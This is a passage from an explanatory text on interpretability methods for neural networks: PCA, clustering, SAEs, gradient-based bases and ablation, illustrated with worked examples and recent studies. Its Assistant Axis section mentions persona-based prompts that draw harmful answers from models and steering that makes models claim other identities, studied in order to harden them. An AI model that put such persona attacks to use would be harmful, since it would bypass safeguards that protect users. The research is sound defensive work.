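In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote the texts, and each concept had 144 for training, half of which contained it. Difference-in-means subtracted the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. PCA took the first component of the activations on texts with the concept. The SAE baseline used the dictionary entry whose description had supplied the concept.

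The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model gave each of the steered model's answers three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one is low. The table gives averages over the four layers.

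| Method in the test by Wu and colleagues | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, entry chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA came last of these methods on both tasks. The gap between the two SAE rows suggests that much of the SAE's trouble with detection came from poor descriptions of its entries, which Wu and colleagues also give as a partial cause. Poor descriptions don't explain PCA's low score, but step 1 of the algorithm helps to. If every text contains the concept, the concept's average effect is part of the mean, and centring removes it, leaving only the differences between the texts. Some trace of the concept can survive because it is stronger on some tokens than on others. Wu and colleagues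 considered it impressive that an unsupervised method beat chance.

Adding the texts without the concept made no significant difference to PCA's results. With those texts included, the concept varies across the data, but so do other properties of the texts, and PCA selects whatever varies most. PCA assumes that large variances mark important structure, which *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) calls a "strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption".

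### Choosing the data first

PCA can do much better if researchers arrange the data so that the concept they care about varies most. Suppose a concept is present in half the texts and shifts activations by 1 unit along the vertical axis, which produces a variance of 0.25. The topic of the text shifts activations along the horizontal axis with a variance of 9. The first component is then the topic, which explains 97 percent of the variance.

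One remedy is to use pairs of contrasting prompts on the same topic, one with the concept and one without it, and subtract one activation from the other in each pair. The topic cancels, so each difference is a vertical arrow of length 1. PCA centres the data by subtracting the mean, which would reduce these identical arrows to zero. Reversing the subtraction for half of the pairs makes half of the arrows point up and half point down, so their mean is already zero and the first component is the concept direction.

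This works only if the pairs match. If the two texts in a pair are independent random choices, the covariance matrix of their differences is exactly 2C, and PCA returns the same components as plain PCA. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, linear artificial tomography, which pairs texts at random and scales each difference to length 1 before running PCA. It scored 0.712 on detection, a little above plain PCA and far below difference-in-means.

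Another remedy is to average activations over many texts. With 100 texts on random topics, the mean has a topic variance of only 0.09, while the concept still contributes 0.25. For a single concept, subtracting two averages is simpler than PCA and gives a direction with a known sign. PCA becomes useful when there are averages or contrasts for hundreds of concepts whose relationships are unknown.

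*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies PCA to 385 directions for pairs of personality traits in a 3,584-dimensional space. The first component explains 37 percent of the variance among these directions and mostly concerns intellect and competence. The second explains 22 percent and separates warm, sociable traits from hostile or withdrawn ones. A 1968 study of how people judge trait words found similar social and intellectual axes. A different list of traits could give different components.

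### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent example of PCA on concept averages. It examines how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent the personas a chatbot can adopt. Developers train language models to behave as a helpful AI assistant, but a model can take on other personas if a user asks.

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, which another language model had helped to list. That model also wrote five instructions for playing each role. Combining these with 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model classified each answer as fully playing the role, partly playing it or not playing it. Lu and colleagues kept full and partial performances separate, dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in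 each remaining group. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, on which they ran PCA. Because the questions were the same for every role, differences in subject matter largely cancelled.

The variance among the averages was concentrated in few directions. Four components explained 70 percent of it in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But the persona components explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations from the models' answers in ordinary conversations.

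The first component had similar meanings in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. Lu and colleagues found that the roles' positions along this component had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less similar across models. The second was similar in Qwen and Llama, where it ran roughly from collective beings to individuals, but different in Gemma. The third had a correlation of only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either of theirs.

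Lu and colleagues averaged the activations from answers in which the model played no special role, to find where the models' normal behaviour lies. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, this average was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. So the largest difference among these personas seemed to be how much they resembled the assistant.

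The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis without PCA, as the default average minus the average of all the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones in a space this large, so the two directions are strongly related. But they are not interchangeable, because a similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

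Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, when playing an economist and asked where it came from, normally named the company that built it. Under steering, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers.

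Constant steering also changes answers that were already normal, so the researchers developed a gentler method called activation capping. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as a threshold, it replaces each activation h by

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

The formula raises the activation's coordinate along the axis to τ if it is lower, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' combined performance on four tests of ability.

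A persona's position on the axis captures only part of what distinguishes it. Angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model that has been playing a demon is more likely to answer a harmful question than one that has been playing an angel. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole assistant persona.

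They repeated the experiments with the first principal component in place of the contrast. Steering along it had similar effects, but capping along it prevented fewer harmful answers. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the default was not at either end. They therefore recommend using the contrast to find the axis in other models. PCA had suggested what to look for, but components with the same rank may not have the same meaning in different models.

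Even the contrast depends on the data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) repeats the procedure for Qwen 3 32B in 30 languages other than English. The cosine similarity between each resulting axis and the English one ranges from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with an average of 0.74. Sampling noise probably explains little of the difference for Swahili, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.89.

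## Why the directions of largest variance may not be the most important

In the work on the Assistant Axis, the largest principal component had a recognisable meaning, and steering along it changed the models' behaviour. PCA does not guarantee either result, because it ranks directions only by variance.

A direction can be important in three senses. It can account for a large share of the variance. It can have a large effect on the output, which researchers measure by ablating it or steering along it. Or it can be interpretable, so that a person can describe it and predict which inputs will score highly on it. Anyone who uses PCA to find out how a network works assumes that the directions with the most variance are also the ones that affect the output most.

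The directions of largest variance need not be the most important to a network's output. Suppose one layer scales a feature by s along some direction, and the next layer multiplies it by 1/s. The output is the same for every s, but the variance along that direction is proportional to s², so raising s from 1 to 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Training might still make useful features larger, for instance because this helps them stand out from interference, so the assumption that variance indicates importance needs testing.

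### Features that a network learns equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute several features of each input at once, with a separate output for each. The features were statistically independent, and in most experiments the networks were more than 95 percent accurate on new inputs, often 100 percent. Each feature therefore had the same role, determining one output. The researchers measured a feature's share of the variance by fitting a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value.

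The simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used an MLP with four hidden layers, whose input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

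A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature, which appears along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, each additional one moved the hard feature down one component, so with four easy features it appeared along the sixth. In another test, they deleted all but the top components from a network's activations. With two components left, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

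For each of the two features, the researchers took the difference between the activation patterns when it was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, so its direction, which had about a tenth of the variance, had more effect on its output per unit of movement.

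### What determines a feature's share of the variance

Networks usually learn simple features first, so the gap could come from the order of learning rather than complexity itself. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Much of the remaining gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "at least one, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. A regression on the final answer misses these, so the researchers repeated the regression using every possible combination of the hard feature's four inputs. The gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature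 first, which suggests that some of the missing variance was in patterns that someone looking only for the hard feature would not recognise.

Features present in 10 percent of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature that shifts activations by 1 unit produces a variance of 0.25 if it is present in half the data, but only 0.09 if it is present in 10 percent. PCA would therefore rank the rarer feature lower even if the network represented both at the same strength.

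Lampinen and colleagues also found that when a transformer had to report eight features of a string of letters one after another, the features it reported earlier tended to account for more of the variance near the output. With English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there are many possible nouns and only two options for number.

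These tendencies vary too much to correct for reliably. Colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for the most variance in convolutional image classifiers, but shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have residual connections. Adding two more objects to the picture reversed the ResNets' bias toward shape. In the simple MLPs, combining some training methods with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the hard feature account for slightly more variance than the easy one.

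These experiments used small networks and artificial data. Thomas Fel and colleagues reported compatible results in 2024 for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also found that simple features tended to matter more to the classifiers' decisions, although complex features still contributed. Variance may therefore be a better guide to importance in ordinary networks than in experiments designed to make every feature equally important.

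### Comparing networks, and computing with encrypted numbers

The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues is mainly about neuroscience, where researchers often compare activity in brains with activations in networks. One common method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between a system's responses to each pair of inputs and compares the pattern of distances with a second system's. By this measure, networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same task.

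Regression has the same weakness. Even if one system's activations predict most of the variance in another's, the two may share only their easy features. SAEs may have it too, because they are trained to minimize squared error, which falls most when they reconstruct high-variance features.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the numbers it stores can look very different from the values it is computing with. A toy version of a scheme published by Marten van Dijk and colleagues in 2010 uses a secret number, say 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), we add to it a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 4,747 = 4,754, and another is 1 + 2 + 2,020 = 2,023. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (for 1) or even (for 0).

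The sum of the two encrypted numbers is 6,777, which leaves a remainder of 10. That decrypts to 0, the correct answer to "is exactly one of the bits 1?" Their product leaves a remainder of 21, which decrypts to 1, the correct answer to "are both bits 1?" These two operations are enough to build any logical calculation, although a practical scheme needs much larger numbers and extra steps to keep the remainders small. PCA on a table of such encrypted numbers would not find the bits, because the numbers reveal almost nothing about them. For example, 4,754 is even and 2,023 is odd, but both represent 1.

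This proves that a system can compute without any readable pattern in its activations, but not that trained networks are likely to do so. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that this kind of inefficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

### Ten neurons that compute a square

Low-variance features are easy to miss, but treating every direction as equally important would not help, because many directions have no effect. A network that approximates x² for x between −1 and 1, using a hidden layer of ten neurons, shows why. Five neurons compute ReLU(x − t), with t equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and respond only to positive x. The other five compute ReLU(−x − t) for the same values of t, and respond only to negative x. The output is a weighted sum of the ten results, with a weight of 0.2 for the two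 neurons with t = 0 and 0.4 for the other eight.

For x = 0.5, three neurons are active, with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26, close to the correct answer of 0.25. The error is never more than 0.01.

The activations lie in a ten-dimensional space, but the output depends only on their position along one direction, w, given by the ten output weights. Moving an activation within the nine dimensions perpendicular to w doesn't change the output.

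If x is equally likely to take any value in its range, the first principal component explains 72 percent of the variance. It gives positive weights to the neurons that respond to positive x and matching negative weights to the others, so it roughly tracks x. But w gives the same weight to both neurons in each matching pair. The contributions therefore cancel, so the first component is exactly perpendicular to w and has no effect on the output. The second component explains 25 percent of the variance and tracks the distance of x from zero, but it is about 37 degrees from w. The variance along w is only 16 percent of the total.

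PCA need not return w, because the table of activations does not contain the output weights. If we changed these weights to 1 and −1 for the two neurons with t = 0, and to 0 for the rest, the network would output x instead of x². It would then use a different direction, but the activations and the principal components would stay the same.

In this network, anyone could find w from the output weights. A layer of a large language model may compute thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons, and many later layers use the results, so the directions that matter are much harder to identify.

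### A few very large values

In language models, the extremely large values mentioned in the first section can also dominate the variance. These massive activations occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 for one token in every hundred and 0 for the rest, while a thousand other coordinates each have a variance of 1. The single coordinate has a variance of 9,900, about 91 percent of the total, so the first principal component points almost exactly along it.

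In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component explained between 70 percent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance, with GPT-2 at 97 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97 to 3 percent, so the component mostly distinguished the first token from the others. Doing so made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B.

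*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that in several transformers massive activations appear in early layers and then persist in the residual stream. They hardly depend on the content of the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as behaving like constants added to the calculation, but notes that setting the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. A direction dominated by massive activations therefore has a large variance and a large effect on the output, which makes it important in two of the three senses, but it carries little information about what the text means.

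A few unusual images can also dominate the first principal component in image classifiers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) found this across many layers of some of the networks it examined. What those images had in common depended on the random numbers used to start training. Excluding the most influential 10 percent of images substantially reduced the component's share of the variance.

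A simple remedy is to remove the first component and analyse what remains. Delisle and Tan call the remaining variance "content variance". With 64 numbers per activation, their sparse autoencoders explained more of it than PCA did but still left 12 to 33 percent unexplained.

### Waves with no underlying oscillation

PCA can also produce regular patterns from data that contain no such regularity. A random walk is a path in which each step goes in a random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when a long random walk takes place in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the components are waves. At step t of a walk with n steps, the coordinate along component k is proportional to

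cos(πkt/n),

and component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is about 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. Plotting the second against the first gives a smooth parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Someone who saw the plot might conclude that the process had a simple two-dimensional structure, when every step was random.

The waves arise because points close together in the walk resemble each other and distant ones do not. The first component captures the broadest difference, between the beginning and the end, which gives half a wave. The second captures the next broadest, between the middle and the two ends, which gives a full wave. Later components add finer waves.

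Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training, but rows of activations can also have a natural order, such as average activations for successive positions in a text or successive years. The theorem does not apply to a table of billions of unrelated tokens, which has far more rows than columns.

Random walks are only one source of such waves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a proof by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from data that vary smoothly over time or space, and from signals that are slightly shifted relative to one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* illustrates the effect of shifts. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump of activity, z(t), but some respond slightly earlier than others. For a small shift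 τ, z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope rises and falls like a wave, and PCA gives it a separate component, so a single bump can produce several components.

Some oscillations are real, such as the sines and cosines in networks trained on modular addition, so researchers need a way to distinguish them from phantom ones. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper also examines a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's vectors for different numbers of protons separated even numbers from odd ones, which noise would not be expected to do.

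### Using gradients to find what the network reads

PCA can find w in the squaring network if we run it on gradients instead of activations. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation lists how fast the output would change if we slightly increased each coordinate. In the squaring network, the gradient is w for every input because the output is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Running PCA on a table of these gradients returns w exactly, as long as we skip the usual step of subtracting the mean, which would turn every row into zeros.

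The matrix that this version of PCA analyses is the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i. Its top eigenvector is the direction along which small changes affect the output most, on average. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training shapes each layer's weight matrix W so that WᵀW is roughly proportional to G. In tests on 121 datasets, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85.

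They also used G to find out which parts of a photograph a network relied on to detect lipstick. G highlighted the eyes, although a person going by the meaning of the task would have guessed the lips. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points.

Gradients show which directions affect the network's output, which PCA ignores, but they have limitations too. The eigenvectors of G are still perpendicular, so they can mix features whose directions are not perpendicular. A feature that affects the output on only a few inputs adds little to the average. Gradients describe only the effects of very small changes, so a ReLU neuron that is switched off has a gradient of zero even if a larger change would switch it on. A direction can also have a large gradient even if the activations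 never vary along it.

Methods that combine activations with gradients avoid the last of these problems. In one of these, the Local Interaction Basis, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start at the final layer and work backwards, applying the following steps to each earlier layer:

1. Run PCA on the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
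2. For every input, calculate the gradient of each feature in the next layer with respect to these directions.
3. Run a singular value decomposition on all the gradients together, and drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer.
4. Rescale the directions that remain by the size of their effect.

In the squaring network's hidden layer, this would leave a single feature, the network's approximation of x². Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method's features were more relevant to the computation than principal components in a modular-addition transformer and a small image classifier. In two language models, including GPT-2 small, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and most still interacted with many others. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition.

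### Checking components by ablation

Another reply is to keep using PCA but test each component by removing it. This works fairly well in the squaring network, where removing the first component leaves the output unchanged and removing the second eliminates about 99 percent of the output's variance. The test correctly shows that the smaller component is the one that matters, but it does not show that the network reads a direction 37 degrees away.

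Results from language models can be harder to interpret. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much worse the model's predictions became without each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Most of these top features helped reconstruct the dominant first component. Each pointed only partly along it, and the parts that pointed elsewhere cancelled out. Removing one upset this cancellation, which made the predictions worse even when the researchers left the first component intact. When they kept the first component out of the SAE's training data, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features in the affected models had a close match in a second SAE.

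Ablation also tests only the directions that researchers choose, usually with PCA, regression or clustering, so a low-variance feature may never be tested. A strong intervention can also mislead, because it may overwhelm a second mechanism that normally contributes to the same behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and looking for parts that the known directions do not explain. That would reveal the missing hard feature in a network with two outputs, but a language model has too many possible behaviours to list.

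## What clustering finds in activations

Clustering groups activations that lie close together, whereas PCA describes activations by directions. A group's average is its centroid, and a researcher can interpret the group by reading the passages that produced its members. Clustering suits a network whose concepts form separate clouds of points, but the most common method returns groups from any data, so finding groups does not show that such clouds exist.

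### The k-means algorithm

K-means tries to place k centroids so that the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centroid is as small as possible.

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and pick k starting centroids, for instance k activations at random.
2. Assign each activation to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

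This example clusters the four dots from the first section, (1, 2), (3, 2), (5, 6) and (7, 6), with k = 2 and the first two dots as starting centroids. The first centroid gets only its own dot. The second gets the other three and moves to their average, (5, 4.67). The dot (3, 2) is now closer to the first centroid, so it switches. The centroids move to (2, 2) and (6, 6), and after that nothing changes. Replacing each dot with its centroid gives the reconstruction from the first section, which explained 89 percent of the variance.

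Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the squared error, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

Explained variance cannot determine the number of clusters, k, because its best possible value never falls as k grows. Researchers often plot it against k and look for an "elbow", after which more clusters add little, but many plots have no clear elbow.

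### Hierarchical and density-based clustering

K-means tends to find compact, round clusters. Suppose two concepts form parallel stripes, each 10 units long and 2 units apart. Separating the stripes explains only 11 percent of the variance, while cutting both stripes in half explains 67 percent. The best k-means solution with k = 2 therefore puts half of each concept in each cluster.

Density-based clustering would separate the stripes. It joins neighbouring points in crowded regions into clusters of any shape and labels isolated points as noise. The researcher has to decide how crowded a region must be to form a cluster, but does not choose the number of clusters. HDBSCAN, a popular version, tries a range of density thresholds and keeps the clusters that persist over many of them.

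Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree of nested groups, but the researcher still has to decide where to cut it. Cutting it low might give separate clusters for greyhounds and poodles, and cutting it higher might give one for dogs.

### Testing whether the clusters are real

If points fill the line from 0 to 1 evenly, with no gaps, k-means with k = 2 puts its centroids at 0.25 and 0.75 and explains 75 percent of the variance. With k clusters, it explains a fraction 1 − 1/k² of the variance, so ten clusters explain 99 percent. With k = 2, it also returns the same two halves from almost any starting point, so neither high explained variance nor a stable result shows that the data contain separate groups.

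A better test compares the activations with artificial data that has the same principal components and eigenvalues, apart from sampling noise, but forms a single smooth cloud. To make each artificial activation, a researcher draws a number from a standard normal distribution for each principal component, multiplies it by the square root of that component's eigenvalue, and uses the results as coordinates along the components. If k-means explains no more variance in the real activations than in the artificial ones, its score is not evidence of clusters.

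Two clusters explain nearly all the variance of points in two tight groups on a line, 75 percent of the variance of points spread evenly along a line, and 64 percent of the variance of a bell curve. The evenly spread points score higher than the bell curve even though they have no gap, so a higher score shows only that the data have some structure beyond their covariance. To find out whether that structure is a gap, one can project the points of two neighbouring clusters onto the line between their centroids and check whether there are fewer points in the middle.

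The comparison should also use activations that were not used to compute the centroids. With 100,000 activations and 16,384 clusters, each cluster has about six activations on average, so its centroid partly reflects random variation among them.

### K-means as a dictionary with one active entry

K-means produces a dictionary of centroids. It rebuilds each activation from exactly one centroid, without scaling it, so its L0 is 1. PCA and SAEs can combine several directions and vary the strength of each.

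K-means with k clusters can never explain more variance than the first k − 1 principal components. This is because two centroids lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and k lie in a flat space of at most k − 1 dimensions, which passes through the mean of the data. PCA finds the flat space with that many dimensions that captures the most variance. For the four dots, two clusters explain 89 percent of the variance and the first component explains 95 percent.

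Ding and He (2004), in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, showed that PCA solves a relaxed version of the k-means problem. For two clusters containing n₁ and n₂ of the n activations, give every member of the first cluster the label √(n₂/(n·n₁)) and every member of the second the label −√(n₁/(n·n₂)). The labels add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. If q is the list of labels and X is the centred table of activations, the squared spread that the two clusters explain is exactly

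‖Xᵀq‖².

K-means looks for the two-valued list q that maximizes this. If the labels can take any values whose squares add up to 1, the best list is the activations' coordinates along the first principal component, up to scaling. PCA therefore gives each activation a graded label, while k-means gives it one of two values. In the four-dot example, splitting the first component's coordinates at zero gives the same two clusters as k-means. In Ding and He's experiments, the lower limit that PCA sets on the squared error was within 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the optimal value.

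Because of this same relationship, k-means has the same weakness as PCA. In the stripes example, the first component runs along the stripes, so both methods miss the gap between the stripes.

In *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation*, Cohen, Elder and colleagues (2014) treat k-means and PCA as versions of one problem, approximating a table by another whose rows all lie in a low-dimensional space. K-means also requires all rows in a cluster to be identical in the approximation. They proved that if the table is compressed first, for instance with an approximate singular value decomposition, the best clustering of the compressed table can be almost as good as the best clustering of the original. This justifies the common practice of running PCA before k-means on large activation tables.

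*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) connects k-means to SAEs. Both divide activation space into regions. K-means replaces every activation in a region with the same point. A TopK SAE has a region for each set of dictionary entries that can be active together, and within each region its output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. A dictionary of 4,096 entries with 32 active at a time has about 10⁸⁰ possible sets, while k-means with 4,096 entries has only 4,096 regions.

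Budd and colleagues also worked out that the most accurate method of this general kind for reconstructing activations is to sort them into clusters and run a separate PCA within each one. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, an SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one local component per cluster. An SAE loses some accuracy because it has to use the same directions in every region, but this allows an entry to keep one meaning across the whole space. The coordinates of a local PCA have unrelated meanings in different clusters.

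### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes in two dimensions. Its horizontal coordinate is +2 for red and −2 for blue, and its vertical coordinate is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If the four kinds of object are equally common, colour has a variance of 4 and shape has a variance of 1. PCA recovers both features, because they are perpendicular and uncorrelated and have different variances. The clusters that k-means finds depend on k.

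| Number of clusters | Best clusters | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red; blue | 80% |
| 3 | Red squares; red circles; blue | 90% |
| 4 | Red squares; red circles; blue squares; blue circles | 100% |

With three clusters, k-means could equally well split the blue objects and leave the red ones together. With two clusters, it may also miss the best solution. If the starting centroids are a red square and a red circle, each blue object joins the red object of the same shape. The algorithm then stops with a cluster of squares and a cluster of circles, which explain only 20 percent of the variance.

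Clustering cannot return colour and shape as separate features for any k, because every object has both properties but belongs to only one cluster. The four centroids still contain the information, since subtracting "blue square" from "red square" gives the colour direction. But someone would have to notice that the centroids form a rectangle, which is much harder with thousands of them.

As the number of features grows, the number of clusters needed to represent them grows much faster than the number of directions. Twenty independent features that are each present or absent have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. K-means needs a centroid for every combination to reconstruct the activations perfectly, while 20 directions are enough if each activation can combine several of them. Most of those centroids would have few or no examples in an ordinary sample.

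K-means can still explain most of the variance with far fewer clusters. With 16,384 (2¹⁴) clusters, it could sort the activations by 14 of the 20 features and ignore the other six. If the features are perpendicular and have equal variance, this would explain 70 percent of the total variance. But each cluster would represent a combination of values for 14 features rather than a single feature.

### Which description the network uses

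Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used the colour-and-shape example to argue that studying a layer's activations in isolation can produce the wrong features. An SAE with four entries could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" and use two for each object, or it could learn the four combinations and use only one. Training for sparsity favours the combinations, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

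As with the squaring network, different computations can use the same activations. Let x be the colour coordinate and y the shape coordinate. In one network, the next layer might use colour and shape separately, choosing an adjective from x and a noun from y. In another, it might have a neuron for each combination of colour and shape. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + 2y − 3) outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects.

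Sparsity sometimes favours separate properties over combinations. If an activation represents every pairing of three colours and three shapes at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active entries, while a dictionary of separate properties needs only six. The Apollo researchers accept this, but they point out that a network does not have to use the sparser description.

One critic replied that it is already valuable to learn that a network represents red things and square things, even if the dictionary divides them up differently from the network. Researchers could also work out the role of "red" by studying how "red square" and "red circle" affect later layers. The Apollo researchers answered that individual neurons also contain all the information, but in the wrong units, and that a decomposition is meant to find the right ones. If finding them requires information from later layers,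 the activations alone were not enough. The researchers did not claim that their examples prove activation-based methods will fail on real models.

### K-means on Pythia-70M

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tested whether clustering could account for the high scores of SAEs. SAEs can explain most of the variance in Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activations with about 100 active entries. Heimersheim had at first considered this fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. But if SAEs score well simply because the activations fall into clusters, a clustering method should do about as well.

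Heimersheim ran k-means on activations from layers 3 and 4 on ordinary web text, using samples of 100,000 and 1 million activations. The comparison was with public SAEs of roughly 4,000 and 16,000 entries, and k-means used the same numbers of clusters. K-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often explained more than 90 percent. Running PCA before clustering, which allowed a comparison at higher L0, also did about as well as basic SAEs. Heimersheim looked quickly at some examples, and each cluster seemed to have a single meaning, much as SAE entries do, but he did not test this systematically.

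The first version of the results made SAEs look much worse, reporting that k-means explained up to 90 percent of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match it. Joshua Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce this and got only about 60 percent, or 72 percent using Heimersheim's formula. Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean, but this mattered little. The larger error was that the scores for k-means and for the SAEs used different definitions of explained variance.

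The k-means score was a ratio of two totals, as defined in the first section. The published SAE scores were averages of the ratios for individual activations, a method that gives more weight to activations near the mean. For the same reconstruction of the two clusters of dots, the first definition gives 0.89 and the second gives 0.86. Heimersheim then recalculated all the scores with one definition, which gave the range of 72 to 87 percent.

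Engels also reported provisional figures for GPT-2. K-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87 percent of the variance, and an SAE with an L0 of 32 explained about 95 percent. In an earlier test, an SAE with an L0 of 4 had done about as well as k-means.

Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result isn't evidence for or against SAEs. Reconstruction may not be the most important comparison, because SAEs might be much better than k-means at preserving the model's predictions when their output replaces the original activations. The result may also depend on model size. One commenter suggested that small models mostly represent the current token, which makes their activations easy to cluster, while activations in larger models may belong to several clusters at once.

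### How much a cluster label can explain

To judge whether 72 to 87 percent is surprisingly high, it helps to know how well k-means could do on data with no clusters. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, provides a limit. Suppose the data follow a bell curve in each of m independent dimensions, with the same variance in all of them. Then k centroids can explain at most

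1 − k^(−2/m)

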